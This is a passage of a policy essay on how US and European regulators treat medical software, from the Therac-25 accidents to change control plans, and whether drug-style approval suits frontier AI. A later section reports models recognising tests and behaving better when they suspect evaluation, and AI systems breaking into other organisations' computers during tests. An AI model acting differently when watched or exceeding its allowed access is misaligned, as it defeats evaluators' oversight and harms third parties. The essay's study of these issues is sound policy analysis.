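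The researchers call this uptake limited and suggest that companies are unsure how to use the plans. But it's too early to conclude much. The final guidance came out on December 4, 2024, so nearly all of these companies had to rely on the draft. Some of the devices are also scanners, whose makers may not expect to retrain anything. A plan also takes work, because the company has to know what it will want to change, design the tests and defend them to reviewers. If it expects one big update in two years, an ordinary 510(k) may be less trouble.

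Regulators are still extending the idea. The FDA has drafted similar guidance for devices of all kinds and listed finalizing it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2026. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which wrote the 2013 definition of software as a medical device, has published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### Can a good process stand in for a tested product?

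The case for judging the process is strongest for ordinary software faults, which the FDA's recall study found mostly begin as design errors. Inspecting how a company designs and tests its software might prevent many such errors at once, while a reviewer of a single submission sees only one product. A good developer can also notice a fault through automatic reports from its users and withdraw a bad update within hours, which is impossible with an artificial hip.

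Reviewers also waste time reading about the same company's procedures in every submission. The FDA suggested in its final report that an appraisal could cover those procedures once, so that reviewers could concentrate on clinical data and cybersecurity. That seems like the most useful idea to come out of Pre-Cert.

But good engineering shows only that the code does what its designers specified. The large mammography studies gave no reason to think computer-aided detection was full of bugs, yet it didn't help radiologists find more cancers. Most of Pre-Cert's measures would have missed this. Complaints were one category, for example, but a woman whose tumor the software missed usually doesn't know to complain.

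The pilot also didn't test its central assumption that companies with rigorous processes produce safe and effective software. The FDA compared appraisals of companies with the paperwork in ordinary submissions, but didn't check whether the companies that did better had fewer recalls or healthier patients. With nine companies, it probably couldn't have. Measures of a company's performance can also become less reliable once the company benefits from scoring well. If a low defect count gets a product to market faster, staff have a reason to log fewer defects. A company that chooses its own measures, as frontier AI developers largely do in their safety frameworks, can choose ones that make it look good.

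Change control plans avoid most of these problems because someone still has to test each new version. The FDA doesn't check the results before release, and it doesn't intend to re-examine the updates later if the company followed the plan, though it expects a summary of them in the next submission.

Under an approved plan of changes, the company judges its own tests. Suppose a retrained model's true sensitivity is exactly at the minimum, so that it has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such models and tests each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰). The FDA asks for fixed criteria, separate test data and a record of failures, but it lets a company test again if the company's own analysis finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Capping the number of attempts would help, and so would having an outside body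 hold the test data.

A plan also can't make up for weak evidence at the start. If the FDA cleared the first version based on stored scans, the updates will usually have to pass a test on more stored scans. The plan can keep accuracy from falling, but it won't show whether patients benefit.

Generative AI fits this system badly, because a plan has to describe specific changes in advance and many medical products run on a model that another company can update at any time. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA intends to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027. The agency also plans to finalize its broader guidance, in draft since January 2025, on what companies should submit for AI devices and how they should manage them throughout the product's life.

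## Why software got lighter rules

Software's lighter rules built up through unfinished drafts, promises not to enforce, and one section of a 2016 law. Neither Congress nor the FDA ever made a single decision that software should need less proof than drugs. At least five explanations are plausible, and each can be tested against real cases.

1. No disaster forced Congress to act. If so, a deadly software failure should have led to a law like those that followed the drug disasters.
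2. Software changes too fast, and depends too much on where people use it, for strict rules to work. If so, no other government should have managed stricter ones.
3. The FDA lacked staff and a settled policy when software spread. If so, the rules should have tightened once it had both.
4. Industry and both political parties wanted the sector to grow. If so, other industries with powerful friends should have gotten similar treatment.
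5. Lawmakers and judges saw advice to doctors as information, or as part of practicing medicine. If so, other products that inform doctors should also have gotten off lightly.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Eleven hospitals and clinics installed one, five of them in the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Most of what the public knows about them therefore comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on lawsuits and government files.

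The machine had two modes. For tumors near the skin, it aimed a weak electron beam at the patient, and magnets spread the beam out. For deeper tumors, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam hit the patient directly.

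AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that prevented this. On the Therac-25 the company left much of the job to software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. In it, the company put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining where the number came from.

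The FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market through the 510(k) process. According to *FDA*, on the teaching site Computing Cases, the machine counted as equivalent to AECL's earlier models because its software was based on theirs. But the earlier models didn't depend on that software for safety.

| Accident | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital that the beam couldn't have failed to spread |
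| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Hip damage that would have required a replacement; died of cancer that November | Blamed a faulty switch and replaced the design |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, later repaired by surgery | Wrote that the machine couldn't have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
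| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Brain damage; died three weeks later | Confirmed the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how to trigger it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Died in April from complications, while already terminally ill | Found a different software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets but stopped checking for edits partway through. She typed fast enough to finish the correction within those eight seconds. The screen showed electron mode and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

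The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54," which the manual didn't explain. It also displayed a dose that was too low, because the beam had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators were used to doing because these machines often stopped for harmless reasons. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the second dose hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for an ordinary treatment.

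Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, with the same result. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

The last Yakima accident had a different cause. A counter determined whether the software checked the turntable's position, and it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

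### What the FDA did about it

The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. Manufacturers then had to report injuries, but hospitals didn't. A government study found that the agency learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. AECL told Yakima there had apparently been no similar injuries, and Hager recalled getting the same answer.

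Once the FDA knew, it moved fairly quickly. AECL had told customers by letter to pry off the key that moved the cursor up and tape over the contacts, without explaining the danger. In May 1986 the agency rejected that letter, declared the machine defective under a 1968 law on radiation-emitting products, and demanded a plan to fix it. AECL needed five revisions and more than a year to produce an acceptable final plan, and the second Yakima patient received his overdose during that time. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had installed them yet.

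In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail, as Leveson and Turner report. The FDA then had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and it insisted on hardware that would shut off the beam whatever the software did. However, according to Computing Cases, the agency in the mid-1980s could recommend a recall but couldn't order one.

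The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices, a reporting rule that might have exposed the Therac-25 much sooner. It also gave the FDA authority over how companies design devices. Companies had argued that the agency had no such authority, and the act settled the question, according to MD+DI's *A Brief History of FDA Good Manufacturing Practices*. The FDA used this authority in its 1996 quality rule.

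A statute followed the Therac-25 accidents, but it wasn't about software and didn't require proof before sale. The accidents may not have been the main reason for it. FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule* traces the design provisions to recall data showing that poor design caused almost half of all device recalls, and doesn't mention the Therac-25.

### Why the accidents didn't lead to a drug-style law

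The harm was small compared with the drug disasters, and it came to light slowly. Six patients in four places had burns that their doctors at first blamed on cancer, ordinary side effects or, in one case, a heating pad.

Controlled trials also probably wouldn't have caught the fault. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. If the true rate of overdoses was about 1 in 500, a trial with 300 patients would have had a 55 percent chance of seeing none. The machine also delivered radiation to tumors, as its maker claimed. Better engineering was the obvious remedy, which is roughly what the 1996 rule required.

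But laws passed after disasters don't always address what went wrong. After thalidomide, Congress could require proof that drugs worked because a bill was already pending, as one had been in 1937. No comparable software bill seems to have been pending in 1987. The FDA could also act against the Therac-25 under existing law, whereas in 1937 it had to rely on the drug being mislabeled as an "elixir."

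Software has had disasters, but its worst one didn't expose a gap that only a new approval law could fill. Later accidents haven't changed this. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that similar radiation overdoses continued for decades, and that the FDA's follow-through was weak after an impressive start. The design rules have survived, though. Under the FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), companies now follow an international standard that the agency considers substantially similar to its old rule.

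### Laboratory tests got the same treatment

Laboratory-developed tests had the same history as software, which suggests that the lighter rules didn't come from something special about software. A laboratory designs and runs these tests itself instead of buying a kit from a manufacturer. Some genetic tests for cancer risk are examples.

After 1976 the FDA mostly left these tests alone. A single hospital lab typically made them by hand in small numbers. Papagiannopoulos describes what followed in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA first suggested that it might have authority over the tests in a 1992 draft, but backed down when laboratories objected. By 2010 large companies were selling complex tests nationwide, and the agency announced that it was reconsidering. In 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation. In 2016 a House committee told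 it to stop and wait for Congress, which never passed any of the bills it considered.

The FDA finally issued a rule in May 2024 that treated the tests as devices. It estimated that the rule would cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades. The rule would initially affect about 79,000 existing tests, plus about 10,000 new ones each year. The new tests alone would far outnumber the devices the agency clears each year through the 510(k) process, although many of those tests wouldn't have needed review before sale.

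In March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. He held that every term in the definition of a device refers to a physical object, while a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform. A surgeon uses scalpels and sutures, he reasoned, but that doesn't make an operation a device. He also noted that Congress had passed separate laws for laboratories, most recently in 1988, which would have made little sense if the FDA already had authority over their tests. The FDA argued that the laboratory laws deal with how well staff run a test, while device law deals with whether the test is well designed. It didn't appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old text in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*.

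The judge was also troubled that, if the tests had always been devices, as the FDA claimed, a whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's restraint. A rule becomes less credible the longer a regulator declines to enforce it. Decision support software followed a similar path, except that Congress wrote the exemption instead of a court.

This history counts against any explanation that depends on the nature of software. It supports the idea that officials and judges are reluctant to regulate whatever looks like professional advice, and it fits the idea that an organized industry that has grown up without rules can block new ones fairly easily. Scandal wasn't enough to change the law here either, since no statute followed the collapse of Theranos, which sold unreliable blood tests until 2016 and offered most of them as laboratory-developed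 tests.

The comparison with laboratories is limited because they have never been free of oversight. They must pass inspections and have their accuracy tested several times a year, and a doctor or a scientist with a doctorate must direct the more complex work. Software outside the definition of a device faces no equivalent requirements.

Lawyers disagree about whether the decision threatens the FDA's authority over software. One commentary in the National Law Review raises the question of whether the agency may now have to reconsider products that include a service. Another in the same publication notes that Congress recognized in 2016 and again in 2022 that standalone software can be a device. The second argument seems stronger, but a company challenging the FDA can now cite a federal opinion that limits "device" to tangible things.

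### Europe chose stricter rules

The European Union had light rules too. Under its old device directive, most standalone medical software was in class I, the lowest, and companies declared their own products compliant. Since May 2021, Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation has put software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must review products in class IIa or higher before sale.

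The same product can therefore be regulated very differently in the United States and Europe. Software that lists the signs of cardiac amyloidosis in a patient's record and shows a cardiologist the basis for its output can fall entirely outside American device law. In Europe it would probably need outside review, because Rule 11 makes no exception for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

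Governments can regulate software even when the technology changes quickly. But Europe hasn't shown that requiring proof of patient benefit is practical, because its guidance lets companies rely mainly on accuracy evidence. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) examined 100 AI products on sale in Europe, most of which had entered the market under the old directive, and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them.

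Europe has also had trouble carrying out its own rules, with too few review bodies for the work. Lawmakers gave companies whose older software moved up from class I until the end of 2028 to comply, on certain conditions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revisions that would put some software back into lower classes and reduce the overlap between device law and the EU's AI Act.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records. These duties now take effect on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

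Those retreats support the growth explanation. European officials defended both changes mainly as ways to cut costs and help companies compete, and didn't argue that reviewing software is impossible.

### Short of staff, then short of will

The FDA's lack of resources explains much of why it regulated software lightly in the early years. MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs* reports that the agency wrote only one performance standard, for infant breathing monitors, although class II included about 1,100 types of device. Since the FDA couldn't write standards for ordinary hardware, it wasn't going to write them for software.

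Staffing explains much less about the period after 2011. By then the FDA had a policy on mobile apps, which it used mainly to announce what it would leave alone. It tightened its reading of the decision support exclusion in 2022 and loosened it in 2026, and staffing doesn't explain either change.

A bipartisan wish for growth better explains these years. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of electronic health records for most Americans within ten years. In 2009 a Democratic Congress committed billions of dollars to pay hospitals and doctors to adopt them. To collect the money, recipients had to use decision support software, but nobody had to show that it helped patients.

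Drug companies also wanted to grow and have had friends in both parties. One difference between drugs and software is what happens when the government does nothing. A new drug stays off the market if the FDA doesn't act on its application, while software stays on sale even if the agency never finishes a policy for it. Companies that wanted light rules for software therefore only had to prevent a decision, which is much easier than winning one.

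### Payers

Insurers, like the FDA, could have demanded proof. Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary," and private insurers have similar tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes, and that investors value young companies more for FDA clearance than for clinical benefit.

Medicare has sometimes resisted covering devices with limited evidence. In January 2021 it issued a rule that would have guaranteed four years of coverage for devices the FDA had designated as breakthroughs, starting when the FDA authorized them. Medicare repealed the rule that November, before it took effect, partly because the evidence might not show that the devices helped older patients. In 2024 it introduced a narrower replacement that expects companies to fill gaps in their evidence.

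In other cases Medicare has asked for less. In 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software from Viz.ai that alerts specialists to a likely stroke. Medicare required a "substantial clinical improvement" and accepted evidence that the software got patients treated sooner. Since then, devices with the FDA's breakthrough label haven't had to meet that test.

Insurers often have no chance to ask for evidence that software works. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, so a sepsis alert is part of the hospital's overhead. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe insurance as an unofficial enforcer of the drug rules, since patients usually need their drug to be on an insurer's list, but a program that nobody bills for doesn't need to be listed.

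Companies may have more reason to run trials when insurers pay for their specific software. HeartFlow's software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and insurers pay for each analysis. Researchers have tested it in several randomized trials, including one of 1,400 patients in Britain that found it reduced invasive tests but didn't save money. One company's history doesn't prove much, and computer-aided mammography is a counterexample, because Medicare paid for it before the large studies came out.

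In December 2025 Medicare announced a different approach, a ten-year experiment called ACCESS. Companies that use technology to manage chronic diseases earn their full payment only if enough patients reach targets such as lower blood pressure. Blood pressure is still only an indirect measure of whether the treatment prevents strokes. The FDA said it would consider not enforcing some of its requirements for devices in the program.

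### Hospitals and the certification of records

Hospitals could refuse to buy software without good evidence, but most get their software from a company they already depend on. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79 percent had models from the company that supplied their health records. Only 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had checked for bias.

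A small hospital may not have anyone who can run such a check, and each hospital that does one repeats work the vendor could have done once. Leveson and Turner stress that radiation physicists found the Therac-25's first fault, but physicists with time and a broken machine to examine are better placed to find a fault than a nurse manager with an alert.

Federal certification of health record systems had mostly covered functions, such as whether a system could exchange data or check for drug interactions. To give buyers more information, the office that runs the certification program issued a rule in December 2023 requiring companies with certified systems to tell users certain facts about the predictive tools they supplied, including what data the tool was trained on, who should use it and how it was tested. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a company could comply by honestly describing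 a weak study.

The disclosure rule is the closest the federal government comes to requiring evidence for decision support software that isn't a device, and it may not last. In December 2025 the same office proposed dropping it as part of a plan to remove more than half of its certification criteria, arguing that the criteria were a burden on companies.

### The courts

Patients who get hurt can sue, and the prospect of damages might push companies to test their products. Suing is easier if the law treats what hurt them as a "product," because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Otherwise the patient usually has to prove carelessness, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. In one lawsuit over the Therac-25, none of the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned could describe the programmer's training. AECL settled several of the Therac-25 cases,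 including this one, so they produced no ruling on the software.

Judges have often hesitated to call software a product, partly because they treat information differently from objects. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software could be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a program for estimating how likely a defendant was to commit more crimes wasn't a product under New Jersey law.

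The legal distinction between software and products may be shifting. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, insofar as it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under a revised European directive, software counts as a product if a company puts it on the market after December 9, 2026.

Treating advice as information explains the 2016 exclusion for decision support quite well, but it can't be the full explanation. Programs that read mammograms and kits for blood tests also only inform a doctor, yet both are regulated as devices, and Congress chose to keep the mammogram programs under the FDA. Judges and lawmakers seem to protect advice when it resembles something a person might have said or written.

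### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's authority over drugs came from its reputation as well as its statutes. In the 1950s, before the law required it, the agency's reviewers were asking whether drugs worked, and companies went along because doctors and Congress respected the agency. After Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market, few politicians wanted to be seen weakening the FDA.

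The FDA also had allies outside government. In *The Progress of Experiment* (1997), the historian of medicine Harry Marks described how academic doctors campaigned for controlled trials for decades. Carpenter and Ezell add that cancer researchers were critical to the agency's idea of testing drugs in phases. No similar movement pushed for trials of software. Engineers test programs by running them, and radiologists test readers by having them interpret scans, so the FDA adopted methods that both professions already accepted.

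Drug companies also care about their standing with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies make more from new products than old ones, so a profitable company still needs the agency's goodwill for its next application. A company that sells decision support software may never file an application, so it has little reason to seek that goodwill.

Concern for its reputation might also explain why the FDA was firm with AECL but patient with software whose mistakes are harder to see. Patients' burns were visible, and the FDA would have shared the blame for another death. When an alert fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the family rarely learns that software was involved, and few people would blame the FDA for a product it never reviewed.

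This account has a weakness, which is that it can explain almost anything. A crackdown on health record software in the 1990s could have been explained as the FDA protecting its reputation as a guardian, and its actual restraint can be explained as avoiding a fight it might lose. The account is most useful for predicting which failures will get the FDA's attention, namely those that people can see and trace back to the agency.

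### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

The reasons software got lighter rules may have little to do with whether those rules are any good. A staff shortage is a reason to start with the riskiest products, but it doesn't make the others safe. It is also only weakly reassuring that no software disaster led to an approval law, because missed diagnoses rarely look like disasters.

The argument about changing technology and different settings is stronger. Physicists at the University of Chicago had a Therac-20 with the same bug that killed patients in Tyler. Their machine blew fuses whenever new students used it, because the hardware blocked the dangerous beam. A regulator therefore can't judge software safely without looking at what surrounds it. But that is a reason to test in more places and again after changes, as change control plans partly do, rather than to test less.

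Treating advice as information is a good justification for lighter rules when the doctor can catch the errors. A doctor plausibly can when a tool quotes a guideline, but experiments with wrong AI advice make this doubtful when a model gives only an answer.

The case for growth is the hardest to judge. If a program saves patients, some will die for each year that a trial delays it. Errors in a calorie counter or a scheduling tool probably do too little harm to justify a trial. But for software that guides treatment, the argument assumes that the software helps, and nobody has run a study to show this for most of these products.

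## Approval before release as a model for frontier AI

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have the drug rules in mind, not the lighter ones that let most medical software through. They want companies to prove that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is safe before releasing it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, suggested releasing models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June created no such requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

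### A required test and a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call the drug system "approval regulation." The regulator makes a company test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Most other rules for AI don't give the regulator this veto, and some don't require tests either.

| Type of rule | What the developer has to do | Who decides on release |
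|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that the model exists | The developer |
| Disclosure | Report test results, as President Biden's 2023 order required for the largest models | The developer |
| Audit | Let outsiders check its records or its model | The developer, though a bad audit can lead to penalties |
| Conformity assessment | Check the product against set standards before sale, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk uses | Usually the developer, by declaring that the product meets the standards |
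| Approval | Run the tests that the regulator requires and hand over the data | The regulator |

Testing and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more proof than a company would want for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Because a company needs approval, the regulator can also set requirements for how the company runs its tests. Most of the cost comes from those tests, not from the regulator's decision.

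Carpenter and Ezell think device regulation works in much the same way. That is true of premarket approval, but the comparison is weaker for other devices. In a 510(k), the FDA can still refuse clearance, but it may require little evidence, such as the company's tests of its software on a few hundred stored scans.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as making copies of themselves, and independent experts would audit the results. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints his proposal. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes the AI industry, asked for a regulator more like the FDA that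 would weigh a model's risks against its benefits before large-scale release. Marcus recalls in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the senators seemed receptive but nothing happened.

That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would require companies developing advanced general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body. Applicants would have to register information about their models and run programs for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. Because the license would depend largely on a company's procedures, the proposal resembles Pre-Cert, the FDA's attempt to certify software companies, more than it resembles drug approval. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further and drafted a bill that would have required permits for the riskiest models, but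 Congress enacted neither proposal.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gathered experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI to discuss whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many of them answered, "No, at least not in that exact form," and the institute took no position on a new agency. It concluded that FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as a hiring tool, because a regulator can check whether the tool does its job. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so the institute suggested borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. At a minimum, it wanted developers to document their models and training data so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

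### What a molecule has that a model may lack

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of conditions that people rarely notice. The regulator can identify the product and the company, has tests for the likely harms, can observe testing and development, and can punish anyone who goes around it. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, though they thought it might later.

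A molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so results from thousands of patients all describe one product. But anyone with the right access can train an AI model further or connect it to tools that let it act, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and which models to cover. Biden's order set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, just above that of the largest model then in use. Under Trump's order, the government tests what a model can do in cyberattacks, which is a better guide to danger than computation. But the threshold is classified and the order has no public definition of a "covered frontier model," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

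The companies that train frontier models are easy to identify because training is expensive and only a few firms do it. Companies that build products on those models are harder to track. They make decisions that affect safety but often lack the information about the model that they would need to test it properly.

The third condition, tests for known risks, is the hardest to meet. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, how to measure it and what happens to patients who get it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If testers try 3,000 times to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot and fail each time, they can't make a similar calculation, because the next attacker isn't a random draw from the same population, and one who finds a trick that works can share it. Testers also tend to check for dangers they've already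 thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A liver also reacts to a drug the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, but Carpenter and Ezell mentioned in 2024 that training might lead AI models to behave better in tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured whether models could tell the difference by showing them transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model ranked the test transcript as more test-like in 83 percent of pairs, compared with 92 percent for people. That study didn't show that models behave differently as a result, but Anthropic found some evidence of this the same year. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals that went with suspecting a test, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests. A good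 test result is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a drug, and newer models are probably better at spotting tests.

### Who would do the watching

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug in people, and hospitals, ethics boards and outside scientists know about the trial. Even this system has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

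AI developers can test in private. Their safety claims still rest on tests run by the developers themselves or by vendors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The testing can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed or faced reports that one of their systems had broken into another organization's computers during tests, as Taylor (2026) describes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. An approval requirement that applied only at release would have come too late. Drug law addresses this problem by also requiring review before the first human trial. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to train a very large model or to test it on a live network.

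The United States doesn't have a regulator that could handle approval before release. Its testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, though it also oversees food, cosmetics and much else. Developers could pay for the tests, as drug companies pay for trials, but the government would still need staff who could recognize a bad test.

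Frontier models are hard to develop in secret for now because they take an enormous amount of computing power. Governments could require the companies that own large data centers to report big training runs. Such reporting will become less reliable as better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation, or improve an existing model after training with little extra computation.

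Enforcement depends on where the model runs. If users reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, which is much easier than recalling pills that patients already have at home. In 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

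If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them and strip out the safety training, and nobody can recall them. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, supports approval but admits that regulating open models would be nearly impossible. She plays down the problem because only a handful of companies can build frontier models. But any of those companies could publish its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 with R1, which came close to the best American models on many tests. An American regulator's refusal to approve R1 wouldn't have stopped its release.

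Carpenter and Ezell named enforcement and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk as the two main obstacles. Enforcement against a large American company that runs its own model now looks easier than they feared, but the measurement problem has eased much less. If a regulator could apply only one strict test, it would make sense to apply it before a company publishes a model's weights, since that is the only kind of release nobody can undo.

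### Does it work?

Since 1962, drug companies have had to prove that their products work, not just that they're safe. Altman's tests covered only danger, and so does the cyber benchmark in Trump's order. AI Now argues that a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit.

Many chemotherapy drugs are poisons, and the FDA approves them because untreated cancer is worse. If it considered only harm, it would have to reject them. A model that finds security holes in software poses a similar problem, since criminals can use it to break into systems and companies can use it to fix the holes first. A regulator who measured only the model's skill at finding holes would not know whether releasing it would do more good than harm.

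Evidence of benefit is harder to define for a product with no particular purpose. A drug company names the disease its product is meant to treat, while the maker of a general-purpose model can avoid making any specific claim. A regulator could still use several kinds of evidence.

- **Scores on standard tests.** These resemble the accuracy evidence for medical software and have the same weakness. In the British experiment on medical advice, people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. The FDA's idea of testing chatbots for competency would partly deal with this by using actors as patients.
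- **Trials of a few main uses.** The developer might claim that its model helps programmers finish projects sooner or helps students learn algebra, and then run a randomized trial of each claim. Drug approval already works a bit like this, because the FDA approves a drug for named uses and doctors may prescribe it for others. But doctors have training in judging those other uses, and most people who talk to a chatbot don't.
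- **Comparison with the previous model.** The old model usually stays available, so the benefit of a release is only the improvement. If a new model does 5 percent more of its users' tasks but is the first that can help someone make a virus, its overall usefulness tells the regulator very little.

Proof of benefit also matters more when users can't judge the results themselves. A patient can't tell whether a pill prevented a heart attack, but someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet can see whether it worked and stop using it if it didn't. The case for requiring proof is much stronger when one person uses AI on another. AI Now stresses that employers, banks and police forces choose these systems, while job applicants, borrowers and suspects are affected by the results. An employer may be happy with a screening program that wrongly rejects good candidates, because the employer never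 learns of the mistakes. Most such programs are applications, though, so a regulator could demand this evidence without approving the underlying model.

### The case for and against approval

Javorsky argues for approval mainly on the basis of incentives. A company that spends an extra six months on safety while its rivals don't may lose its customers. If every company has to do the tests, none falls behind by doing them, and the public doesn't have to prove harm after the fact.

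In a debate that Shapira published, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, says that anyone selling medicines, cars or airplanes always has to satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. This is roughly right for drugs, but American carmakers certify their own cars, and most medical devices reach the market with no such demonstration. Approval before sale is the exception, so its supporters have to explain why frontier AI should be regulated like drugs.

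The opponents' best-known argument is about delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the general case against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), and returned to it in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). Their example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to this drug and similar ones led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving a bad drug, but rarely for the deaths of people waiting for a good one. Thierer and Chilson add that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

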